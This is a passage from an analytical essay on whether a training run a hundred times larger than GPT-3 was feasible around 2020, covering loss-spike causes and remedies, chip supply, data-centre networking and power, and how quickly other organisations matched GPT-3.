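A company whose chips supported bf16 could avoid this fault at any model size, but bf16 rounds eight times more coarsely than fp16. PaLM's spikes occurred in bf16, so they must have had another cause.

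### Adam's running averages

For each parameter, Adam takes the latest gradient *g* and updates two running averages:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

It then subtracts *ηm*/(√*v* + *ε*) from the parameter, where *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient never changed, *m*/√*v* would be 1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size, and the parameter would move by the full learning rate. Gradients normally fluctuate from batch to batch and partly cancel out in *m*, so the ratio is usually closer to 0.2.

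The step becomes too large when *v* is out of date. Suppose the gradients have been tiny for a long time, then become large and keep the same sign. With *β*₁ = 0.9, *m* catches up in about ten iterations. With *β*₂ = 0.999, a common default, *v* takes about a thousand, and meanwhile the step reaches about six and a half times the learning rate. With *β*₂ = 0.95, it reaches only 1.1 times the learning rate.

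Researchers knew about this fault before GPT-3. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Shazeer and Stern and cite later experiments in which a large *β*₂ produced spikes and a small one did not. *COPUS* (2026) gives the same lag as the cause of spikes that appear when a team enlarges the batch mid-run, though those spikes passed within a few steps.

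However, a low *β*₂ did not always prevent instability at Meta. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) analysed four of the company's runs, all with *β*₂ = 0.95. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters trained without explosive spikes, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion spiked repeatedly. Most of the largest model's spikes passed within about a dozen steps, but for others the engineers had to skip data. The paper describes the instability late in that run as "unbearable".

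They recorded the gradients of each layer and proposed that a spike develops like this:

1. Some early layers learn useful features, and their gradients shrink below *ε*, which was 10⁻⁸. Now *ε* dominates the denominator, and the layer almost stops moving.
2. Because the layer is nearly still and the batches are large, its gradients become almost the same at every step. The ratio *m*/√*v* moves towards 1 or −1 for most parameters, but *ε* hides this.
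3. The rest of the model keeps changing, until some batch produces a gradient above *ε* in the stalled layer. The parameters there all move by something close to the full learning rate at once.
4. A step like this follows the sign of each gradient and ignores its size, so in a space with billions of dimensions it hardly points downhill. The loss rises, which makes the next gradients larger still.
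5. The gradients start to vary again, the ratios spread out around zero, and the loss usually recovers.

The third stage can be abrupt. If a parameter's gradient has settled at 10⁻¹⁰, Adam moves the parameter by about 1% of the learning rate. One batch with a gradient of 10⁻⁷ makes the step about thirty times larger, or 31% of the learning rate.

In this theory, the batch only sets off a fault that has already built up in the optimiser, which explains why Google could skip the data around a spike and later train on the same batches without trouble. The theory also fits the records. In the 546-billion-parameter model, gradients in the early layers grew one step before the loss did, and the two smallest models had no layers with ratios bunched at both extremes. But the largest model was also deeper than the smallest and used a batch 32 times as large, so the four runs can't show that the number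 of parameters was responsible. The theory also doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover after a spike.

Molybog and colleagues come closest to describing a hard limit on model size. They calculate that, for a model in this state, a safe learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of parameters. A model a hundred times larger would need a rate a hundred times lower, which they consider unrealistic. However, the calculation treats the curvature of the loss as random and applies only to layers that have already stalled. In small-scale tests for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, the best learning rate fell only with the square root of model size, which would mean a tenfold reduction for a model a hundred times larger.

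Lowering a single setting, *ε*, may be part of the remedy. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrink towards *ε* as models grow, so they tested different values of *ε* on a model with 4.8 billion parameters at a very high learning rate. Lowering *ε* from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the model diverge. Molybog and colleagues had also suggested lowering *ε*, but warned that very small values work badly with low-precision arithmetic.

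### Attention scores

Attention layers control how much each position in a text draws on the others. For each position, the layer computes two lists of *d* numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*. The score between positions *i* and *j* is

*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*,

and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the scores.

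A softmax turns scores of 1 and 2 into weights of 27% and 73%. If both scores grow tenfold, the larger one gets 99.995% of the weight. The softmax is then saturated, so small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. Here the gradient through the softmax falls by a factor of about 4,000, and the layer almost stops learning. Scores can grow quickly because they are products of queries and keys, so doubling both quadruples the scores.

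Google researchers ran into this while training an image model with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, query-key normalisation, rescales every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. If *d* is 128, no score can then exceed about 11, ignoring any scaling factor the model learns.

Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the fault required a large model. They trained small models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without the normalisation. The loss diverged at high learning rates without the normalisation in two models, one about a thousand times the size of the other, and larger models diverged at lower rates than smaller ones. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3 when the normalisation was used. The fault had therefore seemed to be caused by size because the highest safe learning rate falls as models grow.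 A team that reused the learning rate from its small trial runs could unknowingly exceed that limit in a larger model.

The researchers also predicted a failure. Every model whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest scores in smaller models, measured only 2,000 steps into each run, and concluded that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it diverged. Their standard run of 100,000 steps at that size takes about 1/800 of the arithmetic used to train GPT-3 and would cost about $6,000 at the price Jones assumed.

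This is strong evidence for a removable fault, although it covers slow divergence and not the sudden spikes seen in PaLM. Even with the normalisation, larger models were more sensitive to learning rate. The team also knew which faults to look for because others had already encountered them in large models.

### Output scores and rounding

The model's last layer also uses a softmax, to turn a score for each possible next token into a probability. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting up or down together. Google's remedy for PaLM was z-loss, an extra penalty of

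10⁻⁴ × (log *Z*)²,

where *Z* is the sum of *e* to the power of each score. The penalty is smallest when log *Z* is zero, which holds the scores in place. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and z-loss cured it.

It was less clear why the drift did any harm, since it would make no difference with exact arithmetic. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm came from rounding. Near 100, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so two tokens with scores of 100.0 and 100.2 both end up with a score of 100. The second token should be 22% more likely than the first, but the computer treats them as equally likely.

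To test this, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models for far longer than usual and changed only the precision of the last layer. Models that used bf16 for everything in that layer failed first. Models that multiplied in bf16 but stored the layer's parameters in 32 bits failed later, and those that used 32 bits throughout the layer stayed stable. Rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

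The drift comes from Adam. Across all tokens, the gradients of the last layer add up to zero, so they cannot shift the average score. Adam divides the gradients of rare and common tokens by different amounts, so they no longer cancel. Switching only the last layer from Adam to SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) prevented the failures, as did z-loss. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates and tested no model above 1.4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to larger models.

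These failures also appear late in a run, when a team has already spent most of its budget. Meta's and Google's runs in 2021 and 2022 may have been too short for the failures to affect them much, but a run on 10 trillion tokens would have been at greater risk.

### Testing the remedies separately

The Allen Institute for AI had a practical reason to study stability. One of its open models had spiked often, larger versions spiked more, and its researchers expected the problem to make training at larger scales impossible. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how they tested possible remedies for the next generation of models. They measured a spike score, the percentage of steps on which a quantity is at least seven standard deviations away from its recent average. For the size of the gradient, some of the results were:

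| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Different initial weights | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Query-key normalisation, and normalising each block's output instead of its input | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| No weight decay on the embedding layer | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The starting scores differ because each test had its own baseline, and the researchers made the first one unstable on purpose. Neither of the two normalisation changes worked well alone. With the full set of changes, the institute trained models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

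The Allen Institute's result on initial weights seems to contradict BigScience's. BigScience made its initial weights smaller, whereas the Allen Institute stopped making them progressively smaller in later layers and used a standard deviation of 0.02 everywhere. Both teams were trying to stop signals from growing or fading as they passed through the layers. A standard deviation of 0.02 multiplies the size of a signal by about 1.3 in a 4,096-wide layer, but by about 2.2 in BigScience's much wider practice model. The right value depends on the design, so copying another team's number can do harm. Smaller initial weights did not stop the spikes in the chemistry models described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025).

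The training data also contributed to instability. Batches that caused spikes often contained long repetitions of the same few tokens, and removing documents with 32 or more repetitions eliminated many of the spikes in gradient size. But the same repeated text could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the researchers shuffled the data.

The usual remedies act on different parts of this process:

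| Remedy | What it acts on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | Overflow and underflow | Coarser rounding |
| Query-key normalisation | Attention scores | No direct effect on output scores |
| z-loss | Output scores | No direct effect on attention scores |
| Suitable initial weights | Growth of signals from layer to layer | Weaker influence later in the run |
| Gradient clipping | The influence of one unusual batch | Leaves the built-up fault in place |
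| Skipping data | The batch that triggers a spike | Leaves the built-up fault in place |
| Lower learning rate | The size of every step | Slower learning |

Skipping data seems to have worked less well in experiments than in PaLM's run. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered sudden spikes, new spikes soon followed. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

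### Recent runs with up to 1.6 trillion parameters

One large recent run suggests that instability does not simply grow with size. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike". The model is sparse and uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, but by the usual estimate its training still took about nine and a half times GPT-3's compute.

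Moonshot used Muon, a newer optimiser that lets a model learn more from each token than Adam does but makes attention scores explode. Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, checks the largest attention score *S* after each update. If *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, MuonClip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √(*τ*/*S*), which brings the score back down to *τ*. With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, it would halve both sets of weights. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, the correction applies only to the parts of a layer that need it and stopped later in the run, once the scores had fallen. In tests for *Musec* (2026), a small model trained with MuonClip still diverged at a very high learning rate.

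Other recent runs, such as Marin's in 2025, were much less smooth. The K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2, are a better test of the effect of size because the same team trained several sizes with similar methods. The 7-billion-parameter model had 403 spikes in the training that led to the final model, while the 32-billion-parameter model had only 100, even though both saw the same text in the same order. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was the least stable. Engineers and their software rolled it back 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

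At one point this model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Restarting from the latest checkpoint usually led to another spike within a few steps of the same place. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared several hundred steps later. The software restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before the run got through. The size of the gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, so monitoring it would not have helped much.

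The learning rate may explain when spikes occur. In *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model whose learning rate fell during training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. Most K2-Horizon models kept the rate at its peak, and their spikes continued to the end. The one exception was a small model with a falling rate, which had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of its run.

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had instability in a kind of layer that GPT-3 did not have. Its largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, divided into many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Restarting from a checkpoint helped only for a while. The company then chose the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters and capped extreme values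 inside each expert. Both methods worked, although DeepSeek does not fully understand why. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports similar extreme values, which its team stopped with the same kind of cap in the middle of a run.

### New formats and new faults

Lower precision has also brought back problems that bf16 seemed to have solved. Newer chips can calculate with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) tested formats in which a block of numbers shares one scaling factor, and found instability, especially in larger models trained for longer. Storing the weights in 8 bits but keeping the activations in bf16 matched full bf16 training, at least at the sizes tested. With 4-bit numbers, the forward and backward passes can use different scaling factors for the same matrix. *Stable FP4 Training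 via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) corrects this and reports stable training of models with up to 30 billion parameters, with results about 1% short of bf16.

Even bf16 had undiscovered faults. For more than two years, people training the small model GPT-2 with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, reported that the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traced this to rounding errors that accumulate in one direction instead of cancelling out. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) found another rounding fault, which appears late in training, in a newer version of FlashAttention. Fixing it adds 4.7% overhead.

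This history is the best argument against treating instability as a solved problem. Each increase in efficiency has produced faults that earlier remedies did not cover, and a company making a hundredfold jump in 2020 would have had to fix any new ones that arose. But many of these faults came from optional changes. A company could have kept using Adam, bf16 and a model without mixture-of-experts layers, and paid more for computing. People could also avoid the GPT-2 failure long before they understood it, by using ordinary attention or 32-bit arithmetic.

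### Small steps before a large one

Much of what teams needed to know was already available in 2020. Chips with bf16 existed, gradient clipping was years old, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on query-key normalisation. But nobody had yet shown which of these mattered for very large models. PaLM suggests that a team could manage without knowing, since Google lost little by returning to an earlier point in training and skipping some data. Meta's 546-billion-parameter model is evidence that this method may stop working later in training.

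The faults therefore seem more likely to delay a very large run than to prevent it, and a careful company could have limited the delay by increasing the size in stages. Trial runs with 4 and 20 times GPT-3's compute would have added about a quarter to the cost of the hundredfold run. At three months each, they would have added half a year, which still fits within Jones's eighteen months if the company already had the chips. Shorter trials would probably have revealed growing attention scores, but not the failures that Chen and colleagues found only after long training.

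Staged trials would have been most useful for the compute-optimal version of the run, which is no larger than PaLM. The 17.5-trillion-parameter version is much riskier. DeepSeek's largest model has a tenth as many parameters and uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so it offers little evidence about a model that uses all 17.5 trillion for each token.

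## The supply of chips and networks from 2020 to 2022

The company could have fitted trial runs of increasing size into Jones's eighteen months only if it already had its chips. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute required Nvidia or another supplier to make enough chips, one buyer to acquire them, and engineers to connect them in one place.

### How many chips the run needed

The hundredfold run takes 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finishing it in 90 days requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second without a break. The best speed in the OPT-175B run was 147 trillion operations per second per chip, and at that speed the hundredfold run needs 27,500 A100s. That count is somewhat too low, because the 147 trillion probably includes recomputed activations. Counting only the useful arithmetic gives 36,600, close to the 39,000 implied by Nvidia's estimate for GPT-3.

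| Chip and speed | Chips for 90 days | If half the time is lost |
|---|---|---|
| V100 at GPT-3's measured speed | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| A100 at OPT-175B's best speed | 27,500 | 55,000 |
| A100, counting only useful arithmetic | 36,600 | 73,000 |
| A100 by Nvidia's estimate | 39,000 | 78,000 |

The last column assumes that half the time is lost. The OPT-175B run lost slightly less than that and the BLOOM run lost much less, so the column is a pessimistic case for a team that could keep a much larger machine running about as well as Meta kept 124 hosts running.

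Buying the hardware for a training run costs more than the run itself. Jones's $500 million would pay for 50,000 V100s at $10,000 each, used for a year. A company that wanted to finish much sooner would need 160,000 at once, for $1.6 billion, though it could keep using them for years. A100s cost less per unit of computation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a price of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip in 2022 and 2023, and a 2020 list price of $199,000 for Nvidia's own eight-chip server. At those prices, 39,000 A100s would have cost $400 million to $600 million as bare chips, or almost $1 billion in complete servers. The server total is about 5% of what Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent on capital investment in a year.

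### Nvidia's sales

These are Nvidia's sales to data centres, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter ending in | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.97 | 1.90 | 3.26 | 3.62 |
| April | 1.14 | 2.05 | 3.75 | |
| July | 1.75 | 2.37 | 3.81 | |
| October | 1.90 | 2.94 | 3.83 | |

The figures up to January 2021 come from GfxSpeak, a news site for the graphics industry. Most of the later ones come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* and from earnings releases by NVIDIA (2022) and NVIDIA (2023). The figures for April 2021, July 2021 and April 2022 are calculated from annual totals and growth rates.

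The jump in July 2020 exaggerates the growth in chip sales because Nvidia began counting the revenue of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, in that quarter (GfxSpeak, *Nvidia's Q1 FY21 results*). In the year to January 2023, chips and related products accounted for $11.3 billion of the $15.0 billion total, and networking for the rest.

Jones wrote in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the chips for GPT-3 equalled about 1% of a quarter's data-centre sales. He overestimated the share by a factor of about two, since the chips' $5 million price was 0.44% of sales in the last full quarter before his post. A hundred times as many chips, or 50,000 V100s, would be 44% of a quarter's sales, but they would need almost ten months for the run., Finishing in three months, the timetable Jones had in mind, would have taken 160,000 V100s, or 1.4 quarters' sales. His 1% figure implies a full quarter's sales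 for the larger run, which was about right for that timetable.

The number of chips already in use is harder to pin down, because Nvidia did not publish it. Epoch AI estimates the combined speed of all the chips of each generation. Dividing by the peak speed of a V100 or an A100 gives a rough count:

| Date | V100s | A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 620,000 | 11,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 800,000 | 110,000 |
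| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 880,000 | 700,000 |

This treats every chip of a generation as its flagship model. The estimates also show no new A100s in the third quarter of 2020, which can't be right. CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU* reported in May 2020 that the A100 was already bringing in "meaningful" revenue and that the largest cloud companies were among the buyers.

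For 2022, the same method gives an implausible 1.7 million new A100s. At $10,000 each, they would have cost $17 billion, about 50% more than Nvidia earned from data-centre chips in roughly the same period. A separate set of Epoch AI estimates puts sales at about 148,000 A100s for part of the first quarter of 2022, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000. If that part was two months, the whole quarter comes to about 220,000, compared with 290,000 by the first method. The counts for 2020 and 2021 may be too high by a similar margin.

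Even so, enough hardware existed. The run needed about a quarter of the V100s in the world in mid-2020, or about a third of the A100s that Nvidia had sold by the end of that year. A year later, the share of A100s it needed had fallen to 6%.

### The chip shortage

Jones's post came just before a worldwide chip shortage. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the shortage arose. Car and consumer electronics makers cancelled orders early in the pandemic because they expected a slump. When demand recovered, chip factories had already given their production slots to other customers. Buyers then ordered more than they needed, to be sure of getting some, and chipmakers ended up with too much capacity.

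Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much earlier it had to order. Its outstanding commitments to suppliers rose from $2.54 billion in January 2021 to $9.00 billion a year later, or from about four months of production costs to about ten. Nvidia attributed the increase to longer lead times but did not say how long they were. Some of the increase was preparation for higher sales, and the commitments also covered graphics cards for games, which brought in more revenue than data-centre products that year.

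Nvidia sold more chips to data centres despite the shortage. GfxSpeak wrote in early 2021 that demand for the A100's generation had exceeded supply, yet data-centre sales rose by 71% between January 2021 and January 2022. Sales then levelled off, and NVIDIA (2022) reported almost the same figure for October as for July. By then the wider shortage was over. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022.

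Jones thought Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months. He was right that nobody could build a new factory that fast, since CNAS estimates it takes two to four years. But AI chips used only a small part of the advanced production lines at the time, far less than smartphones did. CNAS notes that AI companies long expanded their supply by outbidding other industries for slots on existing lines. A rich buyer could have done this in 2020, though at a higher price, and perhaps with a longer wait once the shortage began.

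### Chips sold and chips connected

All the V100s in the world in mid-2020 could in principle have done the arithmetic for the hundredfold run in 24 days. But they were scattered among thousands of owners and buildings, and many were already running trained models or doing scientific work. The largest group was in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its 27,648 V100s were less than 5% of the total.

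Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They found that Summit was the most powerful in 2019, and that machines with more than 10,000 chips were rare that year.

Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, so it did not have to compete for Nvidia's chips. It still needed production slots at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Google installs the TPU v4 in pods of 4,096, with fast links between all the chips in a pod. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second. At the 46.2% model utilisation that Google reported for PaLM, the hundredfold run would need about 32,000 TPU v4s, or nearly eight pods, for 90 days.

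| Machine | Chips | Time for the hundredfold run without interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, leading machine in 2019 | 27,648 V100s | 18 months |
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000 GPUs | 4 years, if they were V100s |
| Chips used for PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4s | 15 months |
| Google's Oklahoma data centre, 2022 | 32,768 TPU v4s | 3 months |
| The larger of Meta's two clusters | 16,000 A100s | 7 months |

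In May 2022, Google announced that it had eight TPU v4 pods in Oklahoma, so at least one company had enough chips on one site for a very large training run less than two years after Jones's post. The chips within each pod shared a fast network, but that network did not connect all eight pods. This may not have mattered much, because Google trained PaLM on parts of two pods that each held a copy of the model and only had to exchange gradients.

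Nobody is known to have had a machine that large in 2020. Pilz and colleagues estimate that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. This supports a smaller version of Jones's claim. A company could have trained something ten times larger than the existing record without building anything, if it used its best machine for nothing else. A hundredfold increase would have required a machine ten times more powerful still. The fastest company machines improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, so reaching that size at the normal rate would have taken a little over two years. That rate depended mostly on how much companies chose to spend, so it is not a physical limit. The data also cover only 10 to 20% of all such computing capacity, so a bigger private machine may have gone unnoticed.

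### Building a machine large enough

As machines get larger, their total network bandwidth must grow faster than their number of chips. OpenAI's machine had 50 gigabits per second for each chip, assuming eight chips per server, while the A100s in Nvidia's 2021 speed tests had 200 each. At that rate, a network for 39,000 A100s would have about sixteen times the total bandwidth of the network for OpenAI's 10,000 GPUs.

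Engineers usually connect hosts through layers of switches. If each switch has *k* ports, three layers can join at most

*k*³/4

network cards while letting all of them send at full speed. With 40 ports the limit is 16,000 cards, so 39,000 would need switches with at least 54 ports, a fourth layer, or slower links between large groups of hosts. Three layers already take about three cables per card, or 117,000 cables. None of this was beyond the methods of 2020, and slower links between groups would have done little harm if each group held complete copies of the model. But somebody had to design the network, install it and find the bad cables.

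Networking probably cost less than the servers. Nvidia's networking sales in the year to January 2023 were about a third of its chip sales. Many of its customers did not need very fast connections, so a company building one enormous machine might have spent a larger share of its budget on networking.

Summit required 13 megawatts of electricity, or about 470 watts per V100 when the rest of the machine is included. At that rate, 160,000 V100s would need 75 megawatts, nearly six times as much as Summit. Pilz and colleagues found that no AI machine passed 100 megawatts until 2024. An A100 draws about a third more power than a V100, so 39,000 of them would need roughly 25 megawatts. Tianhe-2, a Chinese scientific supercomputer from 2013, already used about as much power (24 megawatts) and had more accelerators (48,000), although its chips were far slower and its network did not have to keep a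 language model's parameters synchronized.

Assembling such machines took longer than running them. Microsoft announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2019. It invested $1 billion in the company that year, according to Mackie (2020) in *Microsoft Supercomputer Announced at Build Among World's Top 5*. Microsoft's machine was ready to announce in May 2020, so if work began with the partnership, it took at most 17 months. Meta's clusters took a year and a half. Both machines were much smaller than the one for the hundredfold run, though a company that treated the project as urgent might have worked faster than either.

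### One buyer or several

If one company had ordered 39,000 A100s in July 2020 and received a fifth of Nvidia's output, the order would have been complete by about the end of March 2021. This is based on Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia added a little under 100,000 A100s in each of the next two quarters with usable data. An order of 78,000, enough to make up for losing half the training time, would have taken until about the end of July 2021.

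For a single buyer, the chips would probably have arrived before the building and network were ready. If construction took eighteen months, as at Meta, the machine would have started work in January 2022 and finished the run that April, three months after Jones's limit. If construction took a year, there would have been time for the run but not for the six months of trial runs on the full machine. The company could have done the trials elsewhere, since a run with four times GPT-3's compute needs only about 1,600 A100s for three months, and a run with twenty times GPT-3's compute needs about 8,000.

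The company would also have had to order most of this hardware before it knew whether the trials would work. Waiting for the results would have saved money if they were bad, but delayed the project by several months if they were good.

Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects at several companies, and supply looks much tighter in that case. Five companies with the same order would have taken nearly every A100 that Nvidia made before April 2021. With V100s, the five would have needed 800,000, more than Nvidia had sold in total by mid-2020. Nvidia could not have supplied that many chips within months at any price. For a while, supply would have limited the size of the machines, and each extra buyer would have lowered that limit for the others.

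That ceiling would have risen quickly. By the same rough count, Nvidia sold about 600,000 A100s in 2021, and five orders of 39,000 would have taken about a third of them. Google could also have used its own TPUs. A rush of buyers in 2020 would probably have delayed some of the projects until late 2021 or 2022, and the companies with the most money and the closest ties to Nvidia would have gone first.

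AI companies are short of chips again in 2026, at a far larger scale. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $89.0 billion in the quarter to July, 78 times those of the last quarter before Jones's post, according to NVIDIA (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100s, but CNAS calls chip production a binding constraint, after two years in which electricity was the most common one. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that its advanced capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough", with demand about three times what the company could make. Despite the shortage, AI companies already have machines far larger than the hundredfold run needed. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips by March 2025 and could do that run in under five days at 40% utilisation.

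## How quickly other organisations matched GPT-3 and what held them back

By 2021, Nvidia could probably have supplied one buyer with enough chips for a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's, but nobody seems to have ordered them for that purpose. The large technology companies may have been unable to carry out such a run, or may not have wanted to. No attempt at that scale is public, so the nearest comparison is how long other organisations took to match GPT-3. A company that matched it within months of seeing that it worked probably already had the means but had lacked a reason to use them.

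*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed study of this question. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours researching it. He surveyed all the models similar to GPT-3 that he could find up to September 2022, examined nine language models closely, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

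### The first models to match it

Cottier found 13 GPT-3-like models. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), he defines such a model as one that predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. He concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a team can waste any amount of it.

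These are ten of the models, mostly with his estimates of when training finished and how good the result was:

| Model | Organisation | Training finished | Months after GPT-3's paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | About May 2021 | 12 | Perhaps similar |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | About June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
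| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | About July 2021 | 14 | Probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | About September 2021 | 16 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar on published tests |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 26 | Similar on published tests |
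| GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI | July 2022 | 26 | Probably better |

Some of the dates could be wrong by several months. Cottier also warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

DeepMind was the first to match GPT-3, finishing Gopher seven months after OpenAI published its model. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 well before that, in October 2019 by Cottier's best guess, so DeepMind was about 14 months behind. DeepMind was also already scaling up language models when GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

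The first declared replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took much longer and was published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier required a replication to have the same design as the original and to score within 2% of it on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualified, with an average about 2% lower on 14 tests. By January 2023 he thought both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, nobody had openly replicated GPT-3 within two years.

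Even so, the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B are a poor measure of the engineering difficulty. Meta did not start the project until roughly 16 months after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier estimates that the project then lasted 78 days, and Meta took another four months to publish the result. Starting later also made the work easier, because by late 2021 the team could rent A100s and use better software.

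### Computing power and experience

Cottier ranks computing power as the main obstacle to developing models like GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Data and new ideas mattered less, since text was cheap to collect and OpenAI had published most of the method. Every organisation that succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on computing. He is 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in the two years after GPT-3 came from a well-funded AI company or a collaboration with one.

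Cottier puts the total computing bill at two to five times the cost of the final training run, with three as his central estimate, because teams also pay for trials and failed attempts. He based this range on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, but the records of OPT-175B and BLOOM support it, with totals of about two to 2.7 times the final run. EleutherAI's total for GPT-NeoX-20B was lower, at about 1.5 times. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group already had experience with smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky".

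Cottier also built a simple model of how experience saves money. In slightly rearranged form, the total computing cost is

*KQcD*/*U*,

where *Q* is the number of operations in the final run and *c* is the list price of one operation on a chip running at peak speed. *U* is utilisation, *D* is the share of the list price that the team actually pays, and *K* is the ratio of all computing to the final run. For GPT-3's operations on rented A100s, *Qc* comes to about $820,000. His examples of a strong and a weak team give very different totals:

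| | Leading laboratory | Four people with some experience |
|---|---|---|
| All computing relative to the final run (*K*) | 2 | 5 |
| Utilisation (*U*) | 50% | 30% |
| Share of list price paid (*D*) | 30% | 63% |
| Total multiplier (*KD*/*U*) | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Total computing cost | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

The weaker team pays nearly nine times as much for the same model. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the difference comes from lower utilisation and more expensive chips, and the rest comes from extra trials. Cottier is 70% confident in the cost model's broad implications, allowing for an error of a factor of two either way. The cost model also doesn't include time, although an inexperienced team would probably take longer.

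In this model, inexperience is a barrier to entry and multiplies the cost of a run, but doesn't limit its size. If the same multipliers applied to a run a hundred times larger, the leading laboratory would pay about $100 million and the weaker team $860 million. Both are below the $1 billion Jones had allowed for. But the $860 million figure is hard to take seriously, because it assumes that someone would keep paying for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of failed trials.

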